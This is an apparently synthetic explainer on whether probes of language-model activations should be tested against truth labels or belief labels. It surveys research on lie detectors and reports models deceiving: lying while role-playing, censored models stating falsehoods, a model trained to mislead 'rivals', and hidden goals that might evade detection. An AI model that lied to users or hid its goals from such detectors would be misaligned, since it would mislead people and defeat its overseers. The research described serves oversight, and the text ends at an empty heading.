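# Ground truth or model belief: choosing labels for testing probes of a language model's knowledge

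## What a probe reads and what its labels say

A language model is a program that continues text. As it processes a sentence, it computes many intermediate numbers. A probe is a small classifier that uses some of these numbers to predict a property of the sentence, such as whether it is true. Researchers want probes because a model's answers don't reliably show what it has computed. Models repeat common misconceptions and state falsehoods when a prompt or a training reward favours them.

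Testing a probe requires a set of labeled statements. Each label can record either whether the statement is true or whether the model treats it as true. The two kinds of label agree on most statements, but where they differ, a probe can look excellent or useless depending on which kind the tester used.

### Activations and linear probes

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the" to explain how a language model works. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A series of layers then updates these vectors. At each layer, a token's vector can draw on the tokens before it but not after it. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, and "Angels" should get a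 high one. The numbers inside the layers are the model's activations. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer.

A model's activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so in "The earth is round", the activations at "The" contain no information about roundness. Researchers therefore usually read the activations at the last word or the full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this choice by copying activations from a run on a true sentence into a run on a false one. The final word and the punctuation after it were among the few places where the swap moved the model's output towards "TRUE".

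Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version of the probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to see what each layer of a neural network contributes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, without taking the text itself as input.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has only two activations per token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the same simplification. If the activations average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones, the probe's weights are the first average minus the second, or (2, −1). A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. This is above 2.5, the score of the point halfway between the two averages, so the new statement falls on the "true" side.

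That method is called difference in means. The common alternative, logistic regression, converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to bring those numbers close to the labels. Marks and Tegmark found that the two generalize about equally well on larger models. With both methods, only the labels determine which property the probe is trained to detect.

### Accuracy and AUROC

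A probe might give three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. If the tester counts every score above 0.5 as "true", the probe gets three of the five right, an accuracy of 60%. With a cut-off of 0.3, the same probe gets four right, or 80%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Three true and two false statements make six pairs. The probe ranks five of them correctly and gets one wrong, where the true statement scores 0.4 and the false one 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

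An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones. Swapping every label in the example while keeping the same scores changes the AUROC from 5/6 to 1/6. The two values always add up to one when one set of labels is the exact opposite of the other.

A probe can have a very low AUROC even when the information is still present in the activations, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows. In the experiment, a model had to report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) truthfully to an "ally" and give a "rival" the opposite. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which is nearly perfect ranking in the wrong direction. A second probe, fitted on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

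### Eliciting latent knowledge

Much of this work goes back to a problem that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, set out at the end of 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people pick the plan whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans look good only because they tamper with the camera. A model that predicts the doctored footage correctly must in some sense have registered the tampering, and eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report it.

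The obvious approach is to add a second output, a "reporter", and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in that training. One translates what the model has inferred into human terms. The other computes what a human would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, so training on the easy cases does not favor the first. The argument is a thought experiment about a simplified model. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

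Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid using human labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, writes each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one version is true, so a probe that reads truth should give the two versions probabilities that sum to 1. Training penalizes the squared difference between the sum and 1. It also penalizes the square of the smaller probability, because a probe that gave every version 0.5 would otherwise incur no penalty. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the two penalties are (0.9 + 0.2 − 1)² = 0.01 and 0.2² = 0.04. With 0.5 and 0.5, they are 0 and 0.25.

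Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, reached 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The more telling test put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prefix barely affected most of the other models, so this part of the evidence comes mostly from one model. Scoring also used labels, because the method finds a direction without settling which end means "true", and Burns and colleagues took whichever reading scored higher.

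In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a supervised probe, a small non-linear network, using 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly built from tables of facts. For example, the row for hydrogen gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a number from another row makes it false. They tested the probe on a topic that was absent from its training data. It averaged between 71% and 83% accuracy depending on the model, while prompting a model with a few worked examples did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that probes of this type failed on sentences containing "not".

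Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements and a harder test. They trained probes on one kind of sentence, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on a very different kind, such as claims about what a Spanish word means. On the larger two of their three models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences got more than 95% of the Spanish items right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a later re-analysis, tested how closely a classifier could match this result from the wording alone, without access to activations. The classifier scored 0.49, compared with 0.97 for the published probes, so surface wording does not explain the result.

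Narrower training data gave worse results. A probe trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" got 7% right on the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% on the 70-billion one. On the smaller model, whatever the probe had found in the first dataset was inversely related to the correct label in the second.

These papers sometimes describe their target as what the model believes and sometimes as what is true. Burns and colleagues wanted to find what models "know", as distinct from what they say, and measured success by how often the answers were correct. Azaria and Mitchell trained on facts from reference tables and described the result as what the model "believes". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal as finding patterns that track the true state of the world when the model's output is untrusted. The word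 "knowledge" fits both descriptions as long as the model is right, because knowing something means believing it and being correct.

### One statement, two labels

Suppose a model has learned the common mistake that Sydney is Australia's capital. The *truth label* of "Sydney is the capital of Australia" records whether the statement is true, so the label is "false". The *belief label* records whether the model takes the statement to be true, as established by some stated procedure, so the label is "true".

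| Statement | Truth label | Belief label | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | true | 0.90 |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | true | false | 0.20 |
| Paris is the capital of France | true | true | 0.95 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | false | false | 0.10 |

This invented probe has an AUROC of 1 against the belief labels. Its AUROC against the truth labels is 0.75, because it ranks three of four pairs correctly. The first two rows are the *disagreement set*, the items on which the labels differ. On those two alone, the probe's AUROC is 1 against the belief labels and 0 against the truth labels. The high score for Sydney is a success if the tester wanted to know what the model believes, but an error if the tester wanted a fact-checker.

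The early datasets were designed to include almost no rows like the first two. Azaria and Mitchell required each statement to rest on information in the model's training data. Marks and Tegmark kept to statements their models were "very likely to understand", so that a failure would indicate a problem with the probe rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein defend the practice by comparing it to interpreting a stranger's language. An interpreter starts with simple matters such as whether it is raining, where the speaker is almost certainly right, and leaves harder topics such as monetary policy for later.

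That is a sensible way to find out whether a model represents anything like truth, but it doesn't test the choice of label. If a model is wrong about 10 statements in 1,000, a probe that follows the model's beliefs perfectly still scores 99% against the truth labels. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a closely related limit, that their data cannot separate truth from "commonly believed".

Belief labels come in two kinds. A model's *default belief* is what it consistently holds under a neutral prompt with no incentive to say otherwise. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) checks this by sampling five answers from the model in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant. A model's *in-context belief* is what it takes to be true at a particular moment, given the text before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024)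 expresses the contrast with default belief as the probability of a hypothesis after a premise, P(H|Q), against its probability alone, P(H).

Schouten and colleagues give the example of a picture the model cannot see. The model has reason to accept that the children in it are wet only if it is given the premise that the picture shows four children playing in water. They found that the outputs of truth probes generally depend on the preceding sentences, including some that should make no difference.

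"Belief" here means a measurable disposition and does not presuppose a mind. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only whether some internal representation can usefully play the role of belief. They want it to be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, and the same across subjects. The model must also use it to produce its output. They leave open the possibility that language models contain no such representation.

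*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) is also careful with the word "deception". It compares two older models' answers with probe readings on the same questions. In one illustration, a model gives "yes" a high probability as the answer to "Is Sting a police officer?" while the probe favours "no". The paper uses "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong, and makes no claim about intentions. Such cases were common on only one of its three datasets. In most disagreements between probe and answer, at least one was uncertain.

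A probe's reading is a poor substitute for a belief label. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Testing a probe against belief therefore requires establishing the belief another way, such as by asking the model repeatedly under conditions that give it no reason to answer falsely.

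## Deciding which label the test needs

The right label depends on how the probe will be used. A company that wants to stop wrong answers from reaching its customers needs labels based on ground truth, while an auditor who wants to know whether a model is lying needs labels based on what the model believes, even if both use the same probe on the same statements.

### Catching errors and supervising unchecked answers

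If a model tells a customer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the customer is misinformed, whatever the model's activations contain. A probe meant to catch errors should flag the answer, so the test has to label it false.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran a test of this kind on 11 models. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and took the labels "correct" and "incorrect" from the dataset. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97. On these questions, they far outperformed two output-based methods, which used the model's own estimate that an answer is true and the spread in meaning among its repeated answers. On standard question sets, the methods performed equally well.

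Cho and colleagues open with the Sydney example and ask whether the model registers its mistake. Their test doesn't answer this question about belief, because the probes were run on answers from the dataset rather than answers the models wrote. Someone who only wants to catch errors doesn't need to answer it, but would still want evidence that the probe works on a model's own answers.

The same label suits a more ambitious use, scalable oversight, which means supervising a model on questions that people can't answer reliably. An engineer who asks a very capable model whether a bridge design is safe wants to know whether it is actually safe, whatever the model believes. But testers can't score a probe on questions that nobody can answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore train probes on the easiest quarter of a dataset and test them on the hardest quarter, for which the researchers still know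 the answers.

They add that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than the people it helps, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a reviewer and a probe are each wrong on 10% of yes-no questions, independently. Both are wrong on only 1% of the questions, so most errors show up as disagreements that someone can investigate. Measuring how often their mistakes overlap requires truth labels.

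Mallen and colleagues assume that the model knows the answer. Where it doesn't, the probe will not find the right answer, and a test with truth labels will count this as a failure. That is the right way to score a probe meant for oversight, since the engineer gains nothing from an accurate reading of a model that doesn't know the answer.

### Catching lies

A sincere mistake is not a lie, so a lie detector should not flag a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduces a dataset for measuring honesty and argues that many earlier honesty benchmarks measured accuracy instead. In its tests, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

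Researchers disagree on whether a lie must also be false. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the relevant belief. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, count only false statements that the model knows are false. Suppose a model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital is told to mislead a user and answers "Canberra". This is a lie under the first definition but not the second, because the answer is true. Such cases are probably rare in ordinary data, but they fall in the disagreement set, where the choice of label matters most. A tester who adopts the second definition needs both a ground-truth label and a belief label for every item.

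### The case for truth labels

Truth labels can be checked against a reference such as an atlas, but belief labels depend on a procedure that can go wrong. Hopkins and colleagues asked models a question neutrally, then again under pressure, for example in a role that gave the model a reason to deny the answer. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a candidate lie. They then had another model, GPT-5, review the candidates with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. In one category, 46% were unstable. They write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

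Belief labels also bring a risk of circular reasoning. To label an answer as a lie, the tester has to show that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that this restricts testers to lies that some method can detect in at least one setting. Because the test leaves out lies that no method can detect, a probe's detection rate may be too optimistic. Truth labels don't filter the test set in this way.

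Ground-truth labels match Mallen and colleagues' goal of tracking the true state of the world. Even researchers looking for beliefs often start with these labels. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training text, which is philosophically more appealing than asking whether they are true. They rejected this as impractical because it is hard to identify the falsehoods a model should believe after training on much of the internet.

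### The case for belief labels

A probe reads activations, so it can recover only what the model encodes. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 statements, wrong about 10 and uninformed about the other 10. A probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly will match the truth labels on the first 80, miss the next 10 and get about five of the rest by guessing, for an accuracy of about 85%. A poor probe on a better-informed model could get the same score, and truth labels alone wouldn't show whether to fix the probe or the model.

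Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, state the objection formally. They write K_M for the knowledge that a model M acquired in training. A statement φ counts as true for the model if P(φ | K_M) reaches some threshold ζ, as false if P(¬φ | K_M) reaches its own threshold, and as neither if both fall short.

Ideally, a probe recovers G_M, the distribution of labels that follows from K_M. In practice, people train it on labels from G_D, a distribution based on human knowledge. This assumes that G_D and G_M are the same. Because the labels are conditional on the statement, the two distributions have to match for each statement, not just in their overall shares of "true" and "false".

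Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that the statement is false, but the model may never have encountered Bissau, in which case the statement lies outside K_M. Testers often can't find out, because they don't know exactly what text a model was trained on. A probe trained on labels for such statements may learn a signal that reflects its makers' labeling choices.

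How much this matters depends on the statements. G_D and G_M should nearly coincide for a capable model on the capitals of large countries, but the gap could be wide on small towns or obscure drugs. The argument also applies in part to the datasets that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built themselves, because the "true" and "false" labels still record facts about the world. Their third group, which uses invented names such as "Staakess", is the only one where they can be fairly sure in advance that the model knows nothing.

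Another advantage of belief labels is that they can cover questions with no agreed answer. Herrmann and Levinstein note that claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" can't go into a truth-labeled test, although people would like to know what models think about them. They also want to find a model's systematic false beliefs, which requires both a belief label to show what the model believes and a truth label to show that the belief is false.

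Truth labels are still suitable for testing whether a probe catches errors. If the test shows that the probe misses many errors, the company shouldn't rely on the probe, whatever the reason. Belief labels help to diagnose the failure. If the probe agrees with the model's beliefs, a better probe of the same kind won't help, and the company needs a better-informed model.

### Which belief counts

A model can give opposite answers in two conversations, so a belief label has to specify which conversation it applies to. For example, Von Klinski and colleagues instructed a model to be a "staunch conspiracy theorist" and asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. The model answered that the government had obviously faked the landing in Hollywood. Under the ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, it answered that the landing was real.

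Cooney and colleagues would call the conspiracy theorist's answer a lie only if the model believed the landing was real while giving it. They want a detector to pick up whatever signal accompanies lying, and a model that doesn't register the falsehood at the time may produce no such signal. The two answers don't show what the model believed while playing the role, because it may have sincerely adopted the false belief, a possibility Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Under this definition, the tester needs evidence of what the model believed in context or has to drop the item.

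Some earlier work, they note, counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted a belief the model held in any context. By that standard the Moon answer is a lie, because the same model says the landing happened when it acts as an assistant. But if playing the conspiracy theorist changes what the model believes, then the standard, taken literally, also makes the assistant's truthful answer a lie, because that answer contradicts a belief the model holds in another context. To avoid this, the tester has to add that a lie must be false, and applying that condition requires the truth label.

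Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this problem by giving one context priority. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the default assistant's belief, so the conspiracy theorist's answer is a lie even if the model is fully in character. They justify this definition on safety grounds, since users see the same incorrect content whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

That is a good reason to flag the answer, but it applies equally to a sincere mistake by the default assistant, which their definition counts as honest. It therefore supports truth labels at least as well as belief labels. The two kinds of label never differ in their dataset, because they discarded every question the assistant got factually wrong. The remaining questions test whether a probe can recover something the model demonstrably knows while it plays a character who denies it.

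The last two definitions agree about the Moon landing but can diverge when a model has learned to give false answers by default. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. Asked about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests, the models often state falsehoods but occasionally answer correctly. Casademunt and colleagues infer that the models have the relevant knowledge and suppress it. Their false answers are then lies if a belief held in any context counts. If only a consistent default belief counts, there is none for a false answer to contradict when the ordinary assistant usually gives the false account.

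Their test combines this view of belief with truth labels. It has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, which they extracted from an uncensored model's answers and checked with another model. The lie detectors have to identify false responses. A model that occasionally answers correctly has some of the relevant knowledge, but it may not have known each fact when it stated the opposite, so some of the "lies" may be mistakes.

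A model also has no default belief about a fact that exists only in the prompt. In one scenario from Hopkins and colleagues, a model plays the spokesperson of an invented drug company. The prompt describes a recall over possible contamination, and the model tells a customer that the packaging was defective. The default assistant has no beliefs about this company, so the tester can only ask what the model believes given the prompt.

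Hopkins and colleagues concede that a model may hold different beliefs while playing such a role. In that case, some of their labels are wrong, and a detector trained on them learns to recognize a change of context. They give this as one possible reason why detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play.

Asking the model neutrally doesn't remove the difficulty, because a neutral prompt is still a context. As Levinstein and Herrmann argue, a model can base its answer on anything in the prompt and anything missing from it, so clever prompting alone can't reveal what it "really thinks". Treating the neutral prompt as the standard is a convention, but testers have good reasons to adopt it, since it is simple and repeatable and contains nothing that obviously encourages a false answer.

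### Known falsehoods as a target

Some researchers want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. Testing a detector for this requires labels for the model's intentions as well as its beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss the simpler target of cases where the model believes X and states not-X, whatever its purpose. They exclude plain errors, such as a wrong answer about an event more recent than the model's training data.

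They argue that known falsehoods should be much easier to produce for a test than strategic deception. They also argue that a model must be able to state known falsehoods in order to deceive, so a detector for them should help with deception too. The second argument has a gap, because a model can mislead people by leaving things out. Hopkins and colleagues make this point about lie detectors in general, which score only what a model asserts. As a partial remedy, Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the model afterwards and running the detector on its replies.

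They also find that the simpler target still has most of the original problems. A model may produce a falsehood as a trained reflex. If developers train it to give wrong answers whenever a trigger phrase appears, it may know that those answers are wrong, it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right, or its output may have little to do with belief.

Fiction creates a second difficulty, because the same text can reasonably be given different labels. One could say that a model that knows it is role-playing always states falsehoods, even when its character tells the truth, or that fiction is neither true nor false.

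Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that it was Qwen, and found it very hard to talk the model out of that identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. In scenarios from the MASK dataset, it almost always said it was Gemini again once it was told to stop role-playing. So "I am Qwen" might be sincere after one prompt and role-play after another. This evidence is behavioral and comes mainly from one family of models, but it shows that testers can't assume a belief carries over from one prompt to the next.

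Testers often have to infer a model's beliefs from its answers. Consistent answers to rephrased questions are usually good evidence of belief. If the model is keeping up a lie, however, its answers in that conversation are unreliable, and the tester has to rely on those from other conversations. The in-context definition best fits the idea of a lie but is also the hardest to apply.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

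How much this difficulty matters depends on how heavily we rely on the detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the *weak hope*, a detector is one of several tools for auditing a model, and a moderate signal is enough. The detector can be useful even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehavior. The tester may only need to show that the model did something it shouldn't have, such as pursuing a hidden goal, and can label each case by that behavior without a belief label.

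The *strong hope* is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is being honest. One such claim is that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A developer could use this claim to argue that the model is safe. Testing a detector for this purpose requires belief labels, with evidence that the model believed the contrary of what it was saying at the time.

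One argument for the weak hope is that people ultimately want to prevent harmful behavior, whatever the model believes. A model could also have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it. Its denial would then be sincere, and a perfect lie detector would not flag it. An argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals to pursue a coherent plan across many conversations. Evidence of such a goal would also be more informative than a single harmful act, which might be a mistake that the model is unlikely to repeat.

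Cooney and colleagues concentrate on the strong hope. They try to reduce the circularity by training models whose written reasoning reveals a belief that their answers contradict. They conclude that current detectors fall well short of the strong hope. Even their belief labels are only probably correct, so a perfect detector might score below 100%. A tester with weaker evidence of belief can still compare detectors, but can't justify a 95% claim.

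### From use to label

| Use of the probe | Label | What the tester has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging wrong answers | Truth | Whether the answer is correct |
| Supervising answers nobody can check | Truth | The correct answers to hard questions that stand in for the uncheckable ones |
| Finding a model's misconceptions | Default belief and truth | What the model consistently holds, and that it is wrong |
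| Recovering what a model knows while it plays a character | Default belief | What the ordinary assistant consistently answers |
| Catching known falsehoods | In-context belief, plus truth if a lie must be false | That the model held the contrary belief while speaking |
| Auditing alongside other tools (weak hope) | Observed misbehavior | That the model did what the audit is looking for |
| Making confident claims about a model's beliefs (strong hope) | In-context belief | The same as for known falsehoods, with strong evidence that doesn't come from the probe |

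## Why ordinary test sets cannot tell the two labels apart

Even a tester who chooses the right label may be unable to tell which label the probe follows. In an ordinary test set, the truth and belief labels agree on nearly every statement, so a probe that follows either one will score well against both.

### Four kinds of item

A statement can be true or false, and the model can believe or disbelieve it. Suppose one probe follows the truth perfectly and another follows the model's beliefs perfectly. Their scores on the four kinds of item would look like this:

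| Kind of item | Probe that follows truth | Probe that follows belief |
|---|---|---|
| True and believed | high | high |
| True and disbelieved | high | low |
| False and believed | low | high |
| False and disbelieved | low | low |

A probe that follows truth and one that follows the model's belief differ only on the disagreement set, which contains true statements that the model disbelieves and false ones that it believes. The remaining items are still useful, because a probe that fails on them follows neither truth nor belief. But adding more of them won't show which of the two a successful probe follows.

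Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sorted models' answers into these four groups. The four models, with up to 14 billion parameters each, answered math problems and questions about which actor played a film character. Lu sampled eight answers per question, kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each. Lu then asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, used this judgment as the label, and dropped pairs in which either judgment was uncertain.

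| Model and subject | Right, endorsed | Right, rejected | Wrong, endorsed | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 2,139 | 168 | 1,719 | 588 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films | 927 | 1,853 | 293 | 2,487 |

Qwen endorsed most of its answers in the math example, including most of the wrong ones, while Llama rejected most of its answers in the film example, including most of the right ones. Across the eight combinations of model and subject, the model's judgment of an answer conflicted with the answer's actual correctness in 25% to 45% of cases. The share is this high because Lu selected questions that the models answered inconsistently.

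Ordinary test sets contain far fewer conflicts between the two labels. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models to mark statements from standard probe datasets as "True" or "False". Seven uncompressed models were right on 95% to 99% of the simple affirmative statements. If we take those answers as a rough belief label, the two labels disagree on only 1% to 5% of those statements.

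The two labels disagree more often on harder datasets, but the disagreement is more difficult to interpret. On CommonClaim, a set of 4,450 ambiguous, malformed or controversial statements, the same models matched the truth labels 75% to 87% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from doubtful truth labels rather than false beliefs. On "either … or" sentences, three of the models were right only 56% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing and may mean that they failed to work out the sentences.

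### How much the label can change accuracy

Let *d* be the share of test items in the disagreement set, and let *a* be the probe's accuracy against the truth labels on those items. Let *g* be its accuracy on all the other items, where the two labels are the same. Each label has only two values, so whenever the probe misses the truth label on a disagreement item, it matches the belief label. Its accuracy against belief on those items is therefore 1 − *a*. Over the whole test set:

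- accuracy against truth = (1 − *d*)*g* + *da*
- accuracy against belief = (1 − *d*)*g* + *d*(1 − *a*)

Subtracting the first from the second gives *d*(1 − 2*a*). Since *a* is between 0 and 1, the difference is always between −*d* and *d*.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 statements, and the truth and belief labels differ on 40 of them. A probe matches both labels on 912 of the other 960. On the 40 where the labels differ, it matches the belief label 30 times and the truth label 10 times.

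- Against truth, it gets 912 + 10 = 922 right, or 92.2%.
- Against belief, it gets 912 + 30 = 942 right, or 94.2%.

The formula gives the same gap, 0.04 × (1 − 2 × 0.25) = 0.02. The probe matched belief rather than truth on 30 of the 40 disagreements, but its accuracy against the two labels differs by only two percentage points. If it had matched belief on all 40, the gap would have been four points. A larger test set with the same share of disagreements would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't widen it.

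Accuracy against truth is even less informative on its own. A second probe that is right on 882 of the 960 items where the labels agree, and matches the truth label on all 40 where they disagree, also scores 92.2%. It gives the opposite answer to the first probe on most of those 40 items, but only its accuracy against belief, 88.2%, distinguishes the two.

AUROC over the whole test set has the same problem. Suppose 500 of the statements are true and 500 are false, with 20 disagreements in each group. This makes 250,000 pairs of a true and a false statement. A probe that follows belief perfectly, and otherwise ranks at random, gets the following results:

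- It ranks all 480 × 480 = 230,400 pairs without a disagreement item correctly.
- It gets half of the 19,200 pairs with one disagreement item right, because the model believes both statements or neither.
- It gets all 400 pairs with two disagreement items wrong.

Its AUROC against truth is 240,000 / 250,000, or 0.96. Most readers would take that for an excellent truth probe.

These calculations assume that every item has both labels. Testers have to leave out statements on which the model has no settled belief, and errors in measuring belief can add false disagreements to the already small set of items on which the labels differ.

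### AUROC on the disagreement set

The remedy is to score the disagreement set separately. The truth and belief labels are opposites there, so a probe's AUROCs against the two labels sum to one. Each pair of a true and a false statement counts towards the AUROC against truth if the probe scores the true statement higher, and towards the AUROC against belief if it scores the false one higher. A tie counts as half a pair towards each.

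For example, a probe might score two true but disbelieved statements at 0.3 and 0.6, and two false but believed statements at 0.5 and 0.8. The true statement scores higher in only one of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 against truth and 0.75 against belief. An AUROC near 0.5 against both labels would mean that the probe either follows some mixture of the two or follows neither consistently.

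The set needs both false statements that the model believes and true statements that it disbelieves. If it contains only common misconceptions that the model believes, every item has the same label under either scheme, so AUROC is undefined because there are no positive-negative pairs to compare. Accuracy can still be calculated, but it is misleading because a probe that gives nearly every statement a high score will seem to follow belief.

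Lu fitted a difference-in-means probe to right and wrong answers in one subject, without using the models' judgments, and scored it separately on answers in the other subject where the model's judgment conflicted with correctness. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The AUROC was 0.567 to 0.874 against the model's judgment and therefore 0.126 to 0.433 against correctness, because the two labels are opposite on these answers.

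The activations came from the end of each answer, before the model was asked whether the answer was correct, so the probe wasn't reading the "Yes" or "No". But Lu notes that the model's judgment could reflect familiarity, fluency or commitment to an answer as well as an assessment of whether it is right.

The same masking can happen with other pairs of labels. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or a different model's.

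On full test sets, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math questions, so a probe could do well by predicting the other model's success. When Ashuach and colleagues scored only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations were better in all nine factual comparisons. The advantage was modest, about 5%, and there was none in math.

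### The ally and rival game

The two labels can also match in a probe's training data. An extreme case is Jayabahu's game, in which the model should tell an ally the secret bit and a rival the opposite. The prompt states the bit, for example that an access flag is 1.

The model replies with one of two letters, and the prompt specifies which letter stands for 0 and which for 1. The letters change from trial to trial, so no letter consistently stands for the true value.

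Each trial has a truth label, the secret bit, and a label for the *prescribed answer*, the bit that the rules require the model to report. The two are always equal for allies and always opposite for rivals. Because the labels match on ally trials, fitting a probe to either set gives the same probe, and testing it on more ally trials can't show which property it follows. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between the labels "perfect aliasing".

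In the main experiment, Google's Gemma-2-9B was trained with rewards for following the rules of the game. After training, it gave rivals the false answer on every evaluation trial. On rival trials, the ally-fitted probe's AUROC against truth was 0.006, averaged over three training runs at the model's final layer. Because the labels are opposites on these trials, the same probe scored 0.994 against the prescribed answer.

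The probe fitted with truth labels on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three runs. Four further training setups, using Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, gave similar results. Probes fitted on ally trials scored between 0.000 and 0.056, and those fitted on both kinds scored 1.000.

Aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe will follow. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the secret bit, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 against truth on rival trials. The property a probe follows can also depend on the layer. In the main experiment, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials correctly in earlier layers and reversed the ranking only in later ones. In one run, its AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27. Mallen and colleagues had seen a related pattern in models fine-tuned to make errors, where later layers sometimes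 followed the model's output.

The experiment has three limits. First, the prompt contains the secret bit, so the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu partly addressed this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, such as the lengths of two queues. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial could read a stated bit by layer 4, but when the model had to work out the bit, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. The delay suggests that the probe wasn't just reading a copy. But this model was instructed to deceive rather than trained to, and it lied to rivals on only about 55% of trials.

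Second, the successful probe had more training data (700 examples compared with roughly 350), including labeled rival trials. Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. A developer whose model has never been caught lying may have no labeled lies to train on.

Third, the prescribed answer is not a belief. The prompt gives the model the true value, and the experiment gives no evidence that the model comes to believe the opposite when it talks to a rival. The score of 0.006 is therefore not an example of a probe following belief instead of truth. The argument about labels still applies, because it depends only on two labels being identical in the training data and opposite in the test data.

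### Refitting the probe for each condition

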